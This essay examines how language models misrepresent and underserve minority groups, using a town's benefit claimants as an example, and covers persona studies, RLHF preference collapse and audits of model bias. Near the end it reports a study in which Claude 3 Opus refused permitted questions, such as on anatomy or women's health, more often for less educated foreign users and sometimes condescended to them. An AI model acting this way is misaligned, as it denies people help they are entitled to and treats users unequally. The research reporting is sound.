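In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected written answers from 3,200 participants across 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then told four models to speak from the perspective of each identity. They used the summer 2023 versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. With six measures of similarity, they tested whether each model's answers were closer to the group's own or to the outsiders' imitations.

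Asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models times six measures). For non-binary people, the count was 16 of 24. On political questions, the counts were 27 of 48 for impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

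Wang and colleagues trace this misportrayal to the training text. Web pages seldom record who wrote them, and when a page mentions "a blind person" the writer may well be sighted, so a model learns what other people say about the group. The explanation also applies to a group that is hardly marginalised. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers about what it is like to be White were closer to those of outsiders than to those of White people, perhaps because White Americans rarely mention their own race. Groups that aren't vulnerable can therefore be misportrayed too, although a vulnerable group has fewer ways to correct the picture. Claimants were not among the 16 identities studied, but journalists, politicians and officials write a great deal about them. If this explanation is right, a model told to answer as a claimant would tend to give the answers that non-claimants imagine a claimant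 would give.

Language models can also misrepresent the moral views of different nationalities. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*PNAS*, 2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to fill in a moral questionnaire as the average person from each of 48 countries. They compared the results with the answers of 90,802 people on six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The models put too much weight on care and too little on purity. Zewail and Figueroa also report that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Morocco and Nigeria. At a conference in May 2026, Zewail and colleagues reported that the stereotyping was worst for the Middle East. Asking in other languages may not solve the problem. Vicario, Bilancini and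 Boncinelli (2026) questioned a multilingual model in several languages, and its judgments still matched Western populations best.

Personas can even move a model's answers away from the group's perspective. *North or South?* (2026) compared models' answers under plain instructions with their answers when told to respond as North Koreans. The persona did not improve accuracy on the North Korean perspective. Of the 873 errors it introduced on that perspective, 640 were shifts to the South Korean or foreign answer. North Korea is an extreme case because outsiders write most of the text about it that is available to a model, but claimants' situation differs mainly in degree.

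### Minorities who vanish

The second problem Wang and colleagues found is flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied much less than those of people in the same group. When the researchers sorted 100 answers from each source onto a five-point scale, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three of the points. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so it is less likely to produce the uncommon answers that only a few members of a group would give.

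A language model simulating a population can leave vulnerable groups out almost entirely. In a 2026 study, Kim Seung-sup's team at Seoul National University had Meta's Llama 3.3 answer questions about disability, sexual orientation and life experience as each of 10,000 fictional Koreans. The personas came from a dataset that Nvidia had built to match national statistics. In the model's answers, none of the 10,000 was registered as disabled, compared with 5.9% of Korean adults, and only five described themselves as disabled. None was gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, and none was born abroad. The team tried 1,000 of the personas on three other models, which erred in the same direction.

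In *Do Large LLMs Amplify Inequality?*, a column for ZDNet Korea, Ahn Kwang-seob (2026) accepts the numbers but disputes the conclusions drawn from them. Ahn, who uses the same dataset in his own work, points out that the team set the model's temperature to 0, which makes it pick the most likely option every time. If the model gave every persona a 5.9% chance of being disabled, it would answer "no" all 10,000 times, whereas drawing answers at random in those proportions would give about 590 disabled people. The model could therefore have the right rate and still report zero. Ahn also notes that the published disability question offered only "yes" and "no", with no option for personas that didn't specify, and that details in the personas, such as a fondness for hiking, could have influenced the answers. He objects most to a lecture poster's claim that language models amplify inequality, because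 the team measured survey answers, not effects on people.

Ahn is right that the zeros don't show what the model has learned about disability, but an agency that used the output as a survey would still find no disabled people in the country. Always picking the most likely answer is also harder on minorities than averaging. The town's pooled survey gives claimants a fifth of the weight, but a model that assigned each resident a 20% chance of being a claimant would produce a town with no claimants. More randomness may not be enough to restore minority answers, either. Wang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, which allows some randomness, and the answers still lacked variety. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's.

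### Fixes and newer models

Giving a language model more detail about a person may not help it answer as that person would. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used American answers to 31 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They gave two models up to eight facts about each respondent, including age, income and religion, and compared the results with the same models' answers without any facts. The facts brought no clear overall improvement and often made the models' answers match the respondents' less well. The match hardly changed for most questions, while a few questions and underrepresented subgroups had a disproportionate share of the distortion.

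Other fixes have done somewhat better. Wang and colleagues found that using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought a model's answers closer to those of Black participants. But a name can't identify someone as a benefit claimant. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation covering 107 countries, in which naming a culture in the prompt reduced a model's bias for 71% to 81% of them. The most promising approach starts with interviews. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans at length and gave each transcript to a model. The model predicted that person's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later, and it was less biased across racial and ideological groups than a model given only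 demographic facts.

The models in these studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Taday Morocho and colleagues used Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, which is newer but far smaller than commercial systems. Zewail and Figueroa say it is unclear whether newer models show the pattern they found. Wang and colleagues predict that misportrayal and flattening will persist as long as companies train models to produce likely text from the web, but this prediction rests on an argument about causes, and nobody has shown that it holds for the strongest current models. An office that bought one would still have to ask real claimants, so that it could compare their answers with the model's.

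### When a proxy is worth using

Consulting a vulnerable group burdens its members. The town has twenty claimants, and every department that wants a vulnerable person's view will ask the same twenty. Some questions are distressing, and some people are too ill to answer. Wang and colleagues accept stand-ins where taking part could harm people, where a study would otherwise cost too much, and in pilot work that supplements human participants. They also think a model does least harm when it labels data or helps a designer think of possible problems, and most when it describes what belonging to a group is like.

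Researchers can also no longer be sure that a person is answering an online survey. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or fake participants. Park Jae-hyuk reports Westwood's estimate that 55 to 97 such respondents could push a national poll of 1,500 people outside its margin of error. It would take fewer to distort the answers of a subgroup of 200 claimants. This is a reason to ask people in person or through an organisation that knows them. It does little to support using simulated respondents instead, since none of the answers would then come from people.

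The case for a proxy is strongest when people cannot speak for themselves. Relatives are right about a patient's wishes only about two-thirds of the time, so some ethicists have proposed patient preference predictors, programs that estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar patients. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea, but many wanted to keep the final decision themselves, and some feared that hospitals would use the programs to deny expensive care or that the programs would be biased against minorities. The stroke figures suggest why the fear of bias is reasonable, since a predictor can score very well overall by giving every patient the majority's answer.

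Nearly all claimants, by contrast, can answer for themselves. A model might help the office draft its questionnaire or find confusing wording, but it is a poor source for what the claimant studies left unknown, such as what claimants care about besides speed and accuracy. In a Korean study cited in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), a model simulated people who had given in-depth interviews and partly reproduced their opinions but not their experiences. Even a perfectly accurate proxy would leave claimants without some of what they gain from being asked. A claimant in a meeting can object to the question, change her mind after hearing the answer, or come back in six months to complain that the office ignored her.

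## How does training on pooled preferences favour the largest group?

Even if claimants speak for themselves, a system may not follow what they say. Suppose the town office asks all 100 adults to help train its website chatbot. Each compares two replies to an applicant whose claim the office has refused. Reply A briefly suggests applying again, and reply B explains how to appeal. All 80 non-claimants pick A and all 20 claimants pick B. Although the office asked everyone directly, training on these answers with RLHF can produce a chatbot that almost never gives reply B.

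### From choices to scores

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each reply a reward *r* and assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward reply's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%.

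Engineers don't know the rewards, so they train the reward model to find the ones that make the recorded choices most likely. In practice they minimise a loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

For a single pair of replies, let *p* be the share of comparisons that A wins and *g* the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The loss is −*p* ln σ(*g*) − (1 − *p*) ln σ(−*g*). Its slope is σ(*g*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest where σ(*g*) = *p*, which gives *g* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the town, *p* is 0.8, so the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

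The groups affect the result only through *p*. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fitted preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group provides. For the town, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people only gives a more precise estimate of this average, while changing the mix changes the average itself. If each claimant made four comparisons for every one a non-claimant made, A and B would win equally often and the gap would be zero.

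A united minority can decide the outcome when the majority is divided. If all the claimants want B, A wins only if more than 62.5% of non-claimants support it. Claimants are most at risk where non-claimants largely agree.

Some developers reduce the minority's influence before training begins. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a review of research that treats training as a kind of voting, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of many prominent systems ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. If the office drew three adults at random for each comparison, A would win 89.6% of the resulting labels, and with five adults it would win 94.2%.

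### From scores to replies

In the last stage, engineers adjust the chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each reply, and π_ref is the policy before this stage. The engineers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best policy has a known formula:

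π(reply) = π_ref(reply) × e^(r(reply)/β) / *Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels out of the ratio between two replies' probabilities. The trained odds of A over B are therefore the starting odds times e^(*g*/β). If the chatbot starts equally likely to give either reply, a gap of ln 4 produces odds of 4^(1/β).

| β | Trained odds of A over B | Chance of reply B |
|---|---|---|
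| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the town's split. At β = 0.1, an applicant would have to ask about a million times to see the appeal explained once. The reward model is the same in every row and gives claimants a fifth of the weight, but strong optimisation almost eliminates their reply. A 60/40 split would become about 58 to 1 at the same β. A β of 0.1 is realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used it by default when they introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. DPO is a popular method that skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum in this simple setting.

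Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse", in which optimisation concentrates on a few high-scoring replies and amplifies majority views. The table exaggerates the effect because real training usually stops before the exact optimum. The starting model also matters, especially when β is large. If the starting model favoured B by 10 to 1, the trained chatbot would still favour B by 2.5 to 1 at β = 1, but would favour A by about 100,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

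Collapse is hard to criticise by counting satisfied users, because it can increase their number. If every adult in the town asked the chatbot once, the β = 1 version would give about 68 of them the reply they prefer (64 non-claimants and 4 claimants). A version that always gave A would satisfy all 80 non-claimants and no claimants. The β = 1 version also serves claimants poorly, giving them the reply they prefer only one time in five.

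### A lower bound on the minority's loss

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to prove that a shared reward must fail a distinctive group. They define a group's alignment gap as how much better the group would do, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, under a policy trained for it alone. Their result is

gap ≥ λ ε (1 − η) / (64 β² *L* *D*²)

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε is its distinctiveness. To get ε, they measure how far the group's preferences are from those of a reference group, and subtract the distance of the next most distant group from the same reference. The remaining letters describe the model. *D* limits the size of the numbers that represent a reply, λ is zero if some of those numbers are redundant, and *L* is large if the policy gives some replies a tiny probability.

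With only two groups, the distance between them, ε, is the same for both, so only their shares, η, differ. The value of 1 − η is 0.8 for claimants and 0.2 for non-claimants, so the claimants' minimum loss is four times as large.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that feedback is unlimited, that the policy gives every reply at least some minimum probability, and that one group is more distinct than every other. In the proof, "minority" means this group, whatever its size. A small group that isn't the most distinct may therefore get no useful bound.

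Chakraborty and colleagues' impossibility result shows that one reward can't exactly fit two groups that want different things. Non-claimants, the larger group, also have a gap above zero. The theorem doesn't show that training leaves a minority worse off than before. The published proof also appears to omit a factor of β in one step and to leave ε(1 − η) unsquared in another. With these steps corrected, smaller and more distinct groups would still have a larger minimum loss, but its size would change, so the published formula isn't a reliable way to calculate what a group stands to lose.

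### What happened in tests

In their experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users. One group preferred answers a primary-school pupil could easily understand, and the other preferred answers only a doctoral student in the field could follow. They trained a single reward model on different mixes of the two groups' preferences and checked how often it predicted each group's choices on test data, where guessing would be right half the time.

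| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6 to 1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority came at small imbalances. A two-to-one majority was enough to push it below chance, and at 10 to 1 the reward model was wrong about the minority more often than right. The overall column falls because it gives the two groups equal weight. A developer who tested on the same 10-to-1 mix as the training data would have measured an accuracy of about 0.69, nearly the same as with equal groups, and might not have noticed the problem.

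The researchers then trained Tulu 2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. They did this for three pairs of opposed groups. At 10 to 1, the trained model won 54% to 56% of comparisons by the majority's standard but only 45% to 46% by the minority's, so the minority would have been slightly better off without the training. Each test used only 50 prompts, so any one result could be due to chance, although all three point the same way. Because GPT-4 supplied both the preferences and the verdicts, the experiment shows what pooling does to users with opposed tastes, but not how strongly real groups disagree.

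A smaller test had the same 80/20 split as the town. A program simulated people choosing between film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short ones. The language model GPT-2, trained on the pooled choices, wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. This is odd, because the majority had no objection to short reviews, and when two reviews were equally positive, 60% of the choices should have favoured the shorter one. A possible reason is that long reviews have more room for praise.

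Pooling can also affect reward models trained on real people's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs of replies for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. These raters differed in their instructions rather than their circumstances, but the pooled training could not take either into account.

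### More than two replies

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether a rater claims benefits. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies in the set. The majority's favourite wins when there are only two replies, but it can lose to a compromise when there are more.

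Suppose we add a reply C, which gives the appeal deadline in two sentences. Non-claimants rank the replies A, C, B, and claimants rank them C, B, A. In the 80/20 town, A scores 0.8, because 80% of people prefer it to each of the others. Only 20% prefer C to A, but everyone prefers C to B, so C averages 0.6 and loses. In a 60/40 town, A would score 0.6 and C 0.7, so C would win even though most people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of acceptability, and note the usual criticism that it favours bland answers. It helps a large minority whose preferences partly overlap with the majority's, but claimants who make up only 20% of the town are too few to benefit.

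The outcome also depends on which replies are in the set. Suppose the office added three rewordings of B to the 80/20 town's set. Still only 20% of people would prefer C to A, but everyone would prefer C to B and to each rewording. C's score would rise to 0.84, above A's 0.8, and C would win without anyone changing their mind. Adding three rewordings of A in the 60/40 town would have the opposite effect, lowering C to 0.52 and leaving A ahead at 0.54. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that are similar to others in the set, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

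The Borda result assumes that each reply can be scored independently of the others. A real reward model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, so changing one score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. Voting theory is therefore only an approximate guide to how a trained system will behave, and some of the system's departures from the theory could hurt the majority too.

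### Small gains for many, large losses for few

So far, each person's preference has counted the same however much was at stake. Suppose reply A saves each non-claimant a little reading, worth 1 unit of welfare, but each claimant loses 10 units, because a claimant who doesn't hear about the appeal may miss the deadline. If A is chosen, non-claimants gain 80 units in total and claimants lose 200, so the town is 120 units worse off. A still wins 80% of comparisons, and the reward gap is still ln 4, as it would be if each claimant lost 1,000 units. With an 80/20 split, A lowers total welfare whenever a claimant's loss is more than four times a non-claimant's gain, but the comparisons contain no information about either amount.

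Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for poorer students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

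Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference training avoids this error, and ranks replies by their average value, if people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every reply. That might be roughly true of matters of taste, such as how formal a greeting should be. It isn't true of the two replies to a refused applicant, because only one of them exposes a particular group to a large loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns a ranking from such pooled choices can always recover the average, even with unlimited data.

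Some information about intensity does get through if people choose inconsistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that people who care a great deal nearly always choose their favourite, while people who hardly care choose almost at random. A number *k* sets how closely choices follow what the replies are worth to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.)

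On that scale, suppose A is worth 0.1 to a non-claimant and nothing to a claimant, while B is worth 1 to a claimant and nothing to a non-claimant. At *k* = 10, non-claimants choose A 73% of the time and claimants almost always choose B, so A wins 58.5% of all choices. At *k* = 1, non-claimants choose A 52.5% of the time and claimants still choose B 73% of the time, so A's share falls to 47.4% and B wins. Claimants do better when people choose less consistently, because the non-claimants' preference is weak and their choices then split more evenly between A and B.

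Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst possible population. A value of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. In the town at *k* = 10, always giving A yields an average of 0.08, while always giving B would yield 0.2, so the ratio is 2.5. Other populations can do worse. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

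(*k*/2) × (1 + e^−*k*) / (1 − e^−*k*)

which is about 1.08 at *k* = 1 and 5 at *k* = 10. RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, its distortion is at least about *k* when *k* is large, and at most in the order of *k*². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with *k*. If engineers also choose the two replies in a pair in a correlated way, no value of *k* keeps the distortion within a fixed bound. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that ordinary populations resemble them.

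Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, nearly achieves the minimum when *k* is large. Instead of using a single score, it looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in direct comparisons. This is good for average utility, but it wouldn't help the town's claimants when everyone votes consistently, because no policy then beats always giving A. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that the method's guarantee covers the whole population but not groups within it, and propose giving different groups different replies instead.

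A high average also gives claimants only limited protection. If each claimant lost 3 units from reply A instead of 10, the town as a whole would gain 20 units from A, and a method with no distortion would always choose it, even though claimants would lose by it. Distortion measures only how well a method finds the best average outcome, which may be unfair to claimants.

Better data could at least show how strong people's preferences are. With only one comparison from each person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between two camps with strong feelings. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to work out which types of people a population contains and in what proportions. This requires a dataset that records which comparisons came from the same rater. How long people take to choose may also indicate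 how strongly they feel.

### When people exaggerate

A system that counted intensity would have to trust people's reports of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. But ordinary preference training already rewards dishonesty, because Borda count does. In the 60/40 town, where the compromise C wins when everyone answers honestly, non-claimants could pretend to like B better than C. C's score would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win with 0.6. If claimants then retaliated by pretending that B was their favourite, B would win with 0.7, and non-claimants would get the reply they like least.

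Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simpler method that other researchers had proposed for the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. The method describes each person's priorities as a list of weights, such as how much the number of lives or the age of the victims should matter, and averages the weights over the population. If there are two groups whose members agree among themselves, the smaller group gets its way in less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, even when everyone is honest. The shortfall grows as the groups' priorities move further apart.

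A drawing with two priorities shows why. Each group's weights are an arrow of the same length, and the average points between the two arrows, closer to the larger group's. Claimants lose most often on the questions where they differ most from everyone else. If they have a fifth of the weight and cases are spread evenly in every direction, they win nearly 20% of disputed cases when the arrows almost coincide, 15.6% when the arrows are at a right angle, and only 6% at 150 degrees.

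The larger group can do even better by exaggerating. If non-claimants tilt their arrow away from the claimants', they can make the average point exactly where they want. When the arrows are at a right angle, a tilt of about 14 degrees is enough. Claimants can exaggerate too, but the larger group always has enough weight to cancel whatever they report. Feffer and colleagues found that the two sides don't always settle on a stable pair of reports, but whenever they do, the majority wins every disputed case.

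The result doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, because this method averages stated priorities. Raters paid per comparison by a contractor also have little reason to coordinate, and they may never learn how the company uses their answers. The town's residents would be in a different position if the office invited claimants and taxpayers to take part as groups and explained how it would combine their answers.

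## Whose preferences and needs do current language models reflect?

If the town office buys a ready-made language model for its chatbot instead of training one, other people's judgments will already have shaped the model. Critics who say that such models favour some groups often conflate three claims: that a narrow set of people supplied the training judgments, that the model's answers match those people's opinions, and that the model serves them better than it serves everyone else. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a contractor in Manila who rates replies by a company's written guidelines may pass on few of his own opinions to the model. And a chatbot that agrees with a claimant about everything can still give her the wrong appeal deadline.

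### Who supplies the judgments

Developers disclose little about their raters. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, but who these workers are is an open question. Companies also keep the process so private that outsiders can't check whether a model's behavior matches the instructions given to its raters.

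*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of the contractors OpenAI hired. There were about 40, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those 19, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The survey didn't ask about income, so it can't show whether any of them had ever lived on benefits. No leading developer seems to have published a comparable breakdown for a 2026 model.

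Academic datasets are more open. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the British and American censuses. The crowdworkers received no guidelines on what makes a good response, and the dataset links each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the rater. Claimants would still be outnumbered in a census-matched sample, but a developer could use the IDs and profiles to separate some groups' ratings or give them more weight, which is impossible when a dataset records only which reply the rater preferred.

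The Community Alignment dataset, with almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, addresses a different problem, which is that raters can only choose between the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, shows that the usual ways of collecting comparisons can't capture some preferences because the replies are too alike. If both replies tell a refused applicant to apply again, a claimant who wants to know about appeals can't express that preference, even if her choice is given extra weight. The researchers therefore deliberately generated replies that differed from one another. Neither dataset identifies the people whose ratings trained the commercial models, but both show what a developer could record about its raters.

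### Whose opinions the answers match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. A model gives each possible answer a probability, which the researchers set against the share of a group that chose it. For one question, the match is

match = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of possible answers, ordered from one extreme to the other. *W* is the average number of steps a group's answers would have to move along this scale to reproduce the model's. The researchers average the match over all questions. Identical answers score 1, and opposite extremes score 0.

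Suppose a poll in the town asks whether a program should decide claims, with four answers from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Non-claimants split 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, and claimants 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that always answers "support" scores 0.80 with non-claimants and 0.63 with claimants, so the scores reflect which group it is closer to. However, a model that picks answers at random would score 0.87 with both groups, which is higher than the first model scores even with non-claimants, whose most common answer is "support".

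None of the models in the 2023 study matched the general public perfectly, and some models trained on human feedback matched it worse than older models without that training. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Widowed people and people aged 65 and over were among the groups the models matched worst. The feedback-trained model from another company, AI21, behaved much like models without such training, so human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

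These results are poor evidence of majority dominance. Well-educated people on high incomes are a minority of Americans, and training on a representative sample should have moved the models towards the public. The raters' own opinions are not an obvious explanation, since few of the contractors in OpenAI's 2022 survey were American, though later models may have had different raters. OpenAI's instructions to the raters could matter more. Strong optimisation can also make a model collapse onto a single answer, which lowers its match with any group whose members disagree, and this may explain part of the drop.

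Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models questions from an American census survey and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. Once they randomised the order, the answers were close to random. Models therefore seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread across the options. If the same is true of opinion polls, a close match between a model and a group may mean very little.

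Later studies look more at variety than at which group a model resembles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 models. Newer models are still poor at reproducing differences between groups when they answer as personas. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), none of six models, including GPT-6 Sol, got the direction of the difference right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison with 60 groups on the strongest current models.

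### Twenty million questions about places

The largest recent audit examines how a model describes people and places. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million queries between March and May 2025. Each query named two places and asked, for example, which had smarter people or better bread. The researchers used 311 such questions for countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. For each question about countries, they compared every pair of the 197 countries twice, once in each order. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose the other country both times.

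The model ranked rich countries, along with China and India, high for smartness and put most African countries in the lowest category, with Chad last. When asked where people were more beautiful in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, it favoured whiter or richer neighbourhoods. But it ranked Iran first for poetry and Nigeria high for music.

The method partly determined these results. The instructions included "You have to pick one", which discouraged the model from objecting that a question was silly, although about 16% of country comparisons still ended in a tie or a refusal. When the researchers asked on ChatGPT's ordinary website which country was best, they got a long answer with several criteria. They also used a small, cheap model through OpenAI's interface for programmers, and asked only in English. On one comparison, about 3% of this model's choices differed from those of the larger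 GPT-4o.

The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the audit does. To show that a model amplifies an inequality, researchers would have to measure that inequality outside the model and compare it with the inequality in the model's output. Kerche and colleagues say they haven't yet compared their rankings with outside statistics and that their account of the causes is interpretive.

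They suggest five overlapping causes:

- there is little accessible text about some places
- the model repeats common pairings of words
- it smooths varied accounts into one
- it recycles stereotypes
- it uses measurable things, such as start-up funding, in place of vaguer ones, such as entrepreneurial spirit

The preference for rich Western countries might come from a majority of documents, but it can't come from a majority of people, since most people live elsewhere. The researchers cite a figure of 93% for English's share of an earlier GPT model's training data. This resembles the claimants' problem in one respect, since people have less influence over how a model describes them when others write little about them, or write unkindly. An imbalance in the training data would arise before any rater compared two replies, so recruiting more African raters might not correct it. The audit doesn't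 show that a user in Chad gets worse help than one in France.

### The same question from different people

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested quality of service more directly. They compared models' answers to 1,817 multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography before each question. The questions are from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which comes from science exams. The people described included a Harvard neuroscientist, an Indian astrophysicist with imperfect English, a Texan with little schooling, and Alexei, a Russian villager with little schooling and imperfect English. The study came out as a preprint in 2024 and appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026.

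On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. To isolate the effect of education, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that were nearly identical except for education. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly with each biography.

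| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude fits the paper's title best, dropping 26 points for the less educated Iranian user. GPT-4 showed no significant difference here, though it lost two to three points for less educated users in another version of the test. Llama did badly after every biography, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so irrelevant text may have distracted it regardless of the user.

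Across all the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.61% of questions asked without a biography. The other two models refused these users slightly less often than when there was no biography. Refusals counted against accuracy, so they explain part of Claude's drop. Claude declined to tell Alexei which bombs release much of their energy as heat, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It answered the same question correctly when there was no biography. It also refused to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia when they asked about anatomy, women's health or the 9/11 attacks.

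The researchers also judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. They read these replies while checking refusals, so the figure may not apply to ordinary answers. Some of the replies look more like impersonation than contempt. In one, Claude apologised that "This ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair", apparently speaking as the Texan. The prompt contained a biography and a question, and did not tell the model to reply to the man rather than as him. If Claude sometimes treated the biography as a role, some of its wrong answers may have been guesses at how a man with little schooling would answer. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way.

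In February 2026, Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* reported the findings in the present tense, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and the other two models date from 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot an office might buy now.

### Newer models

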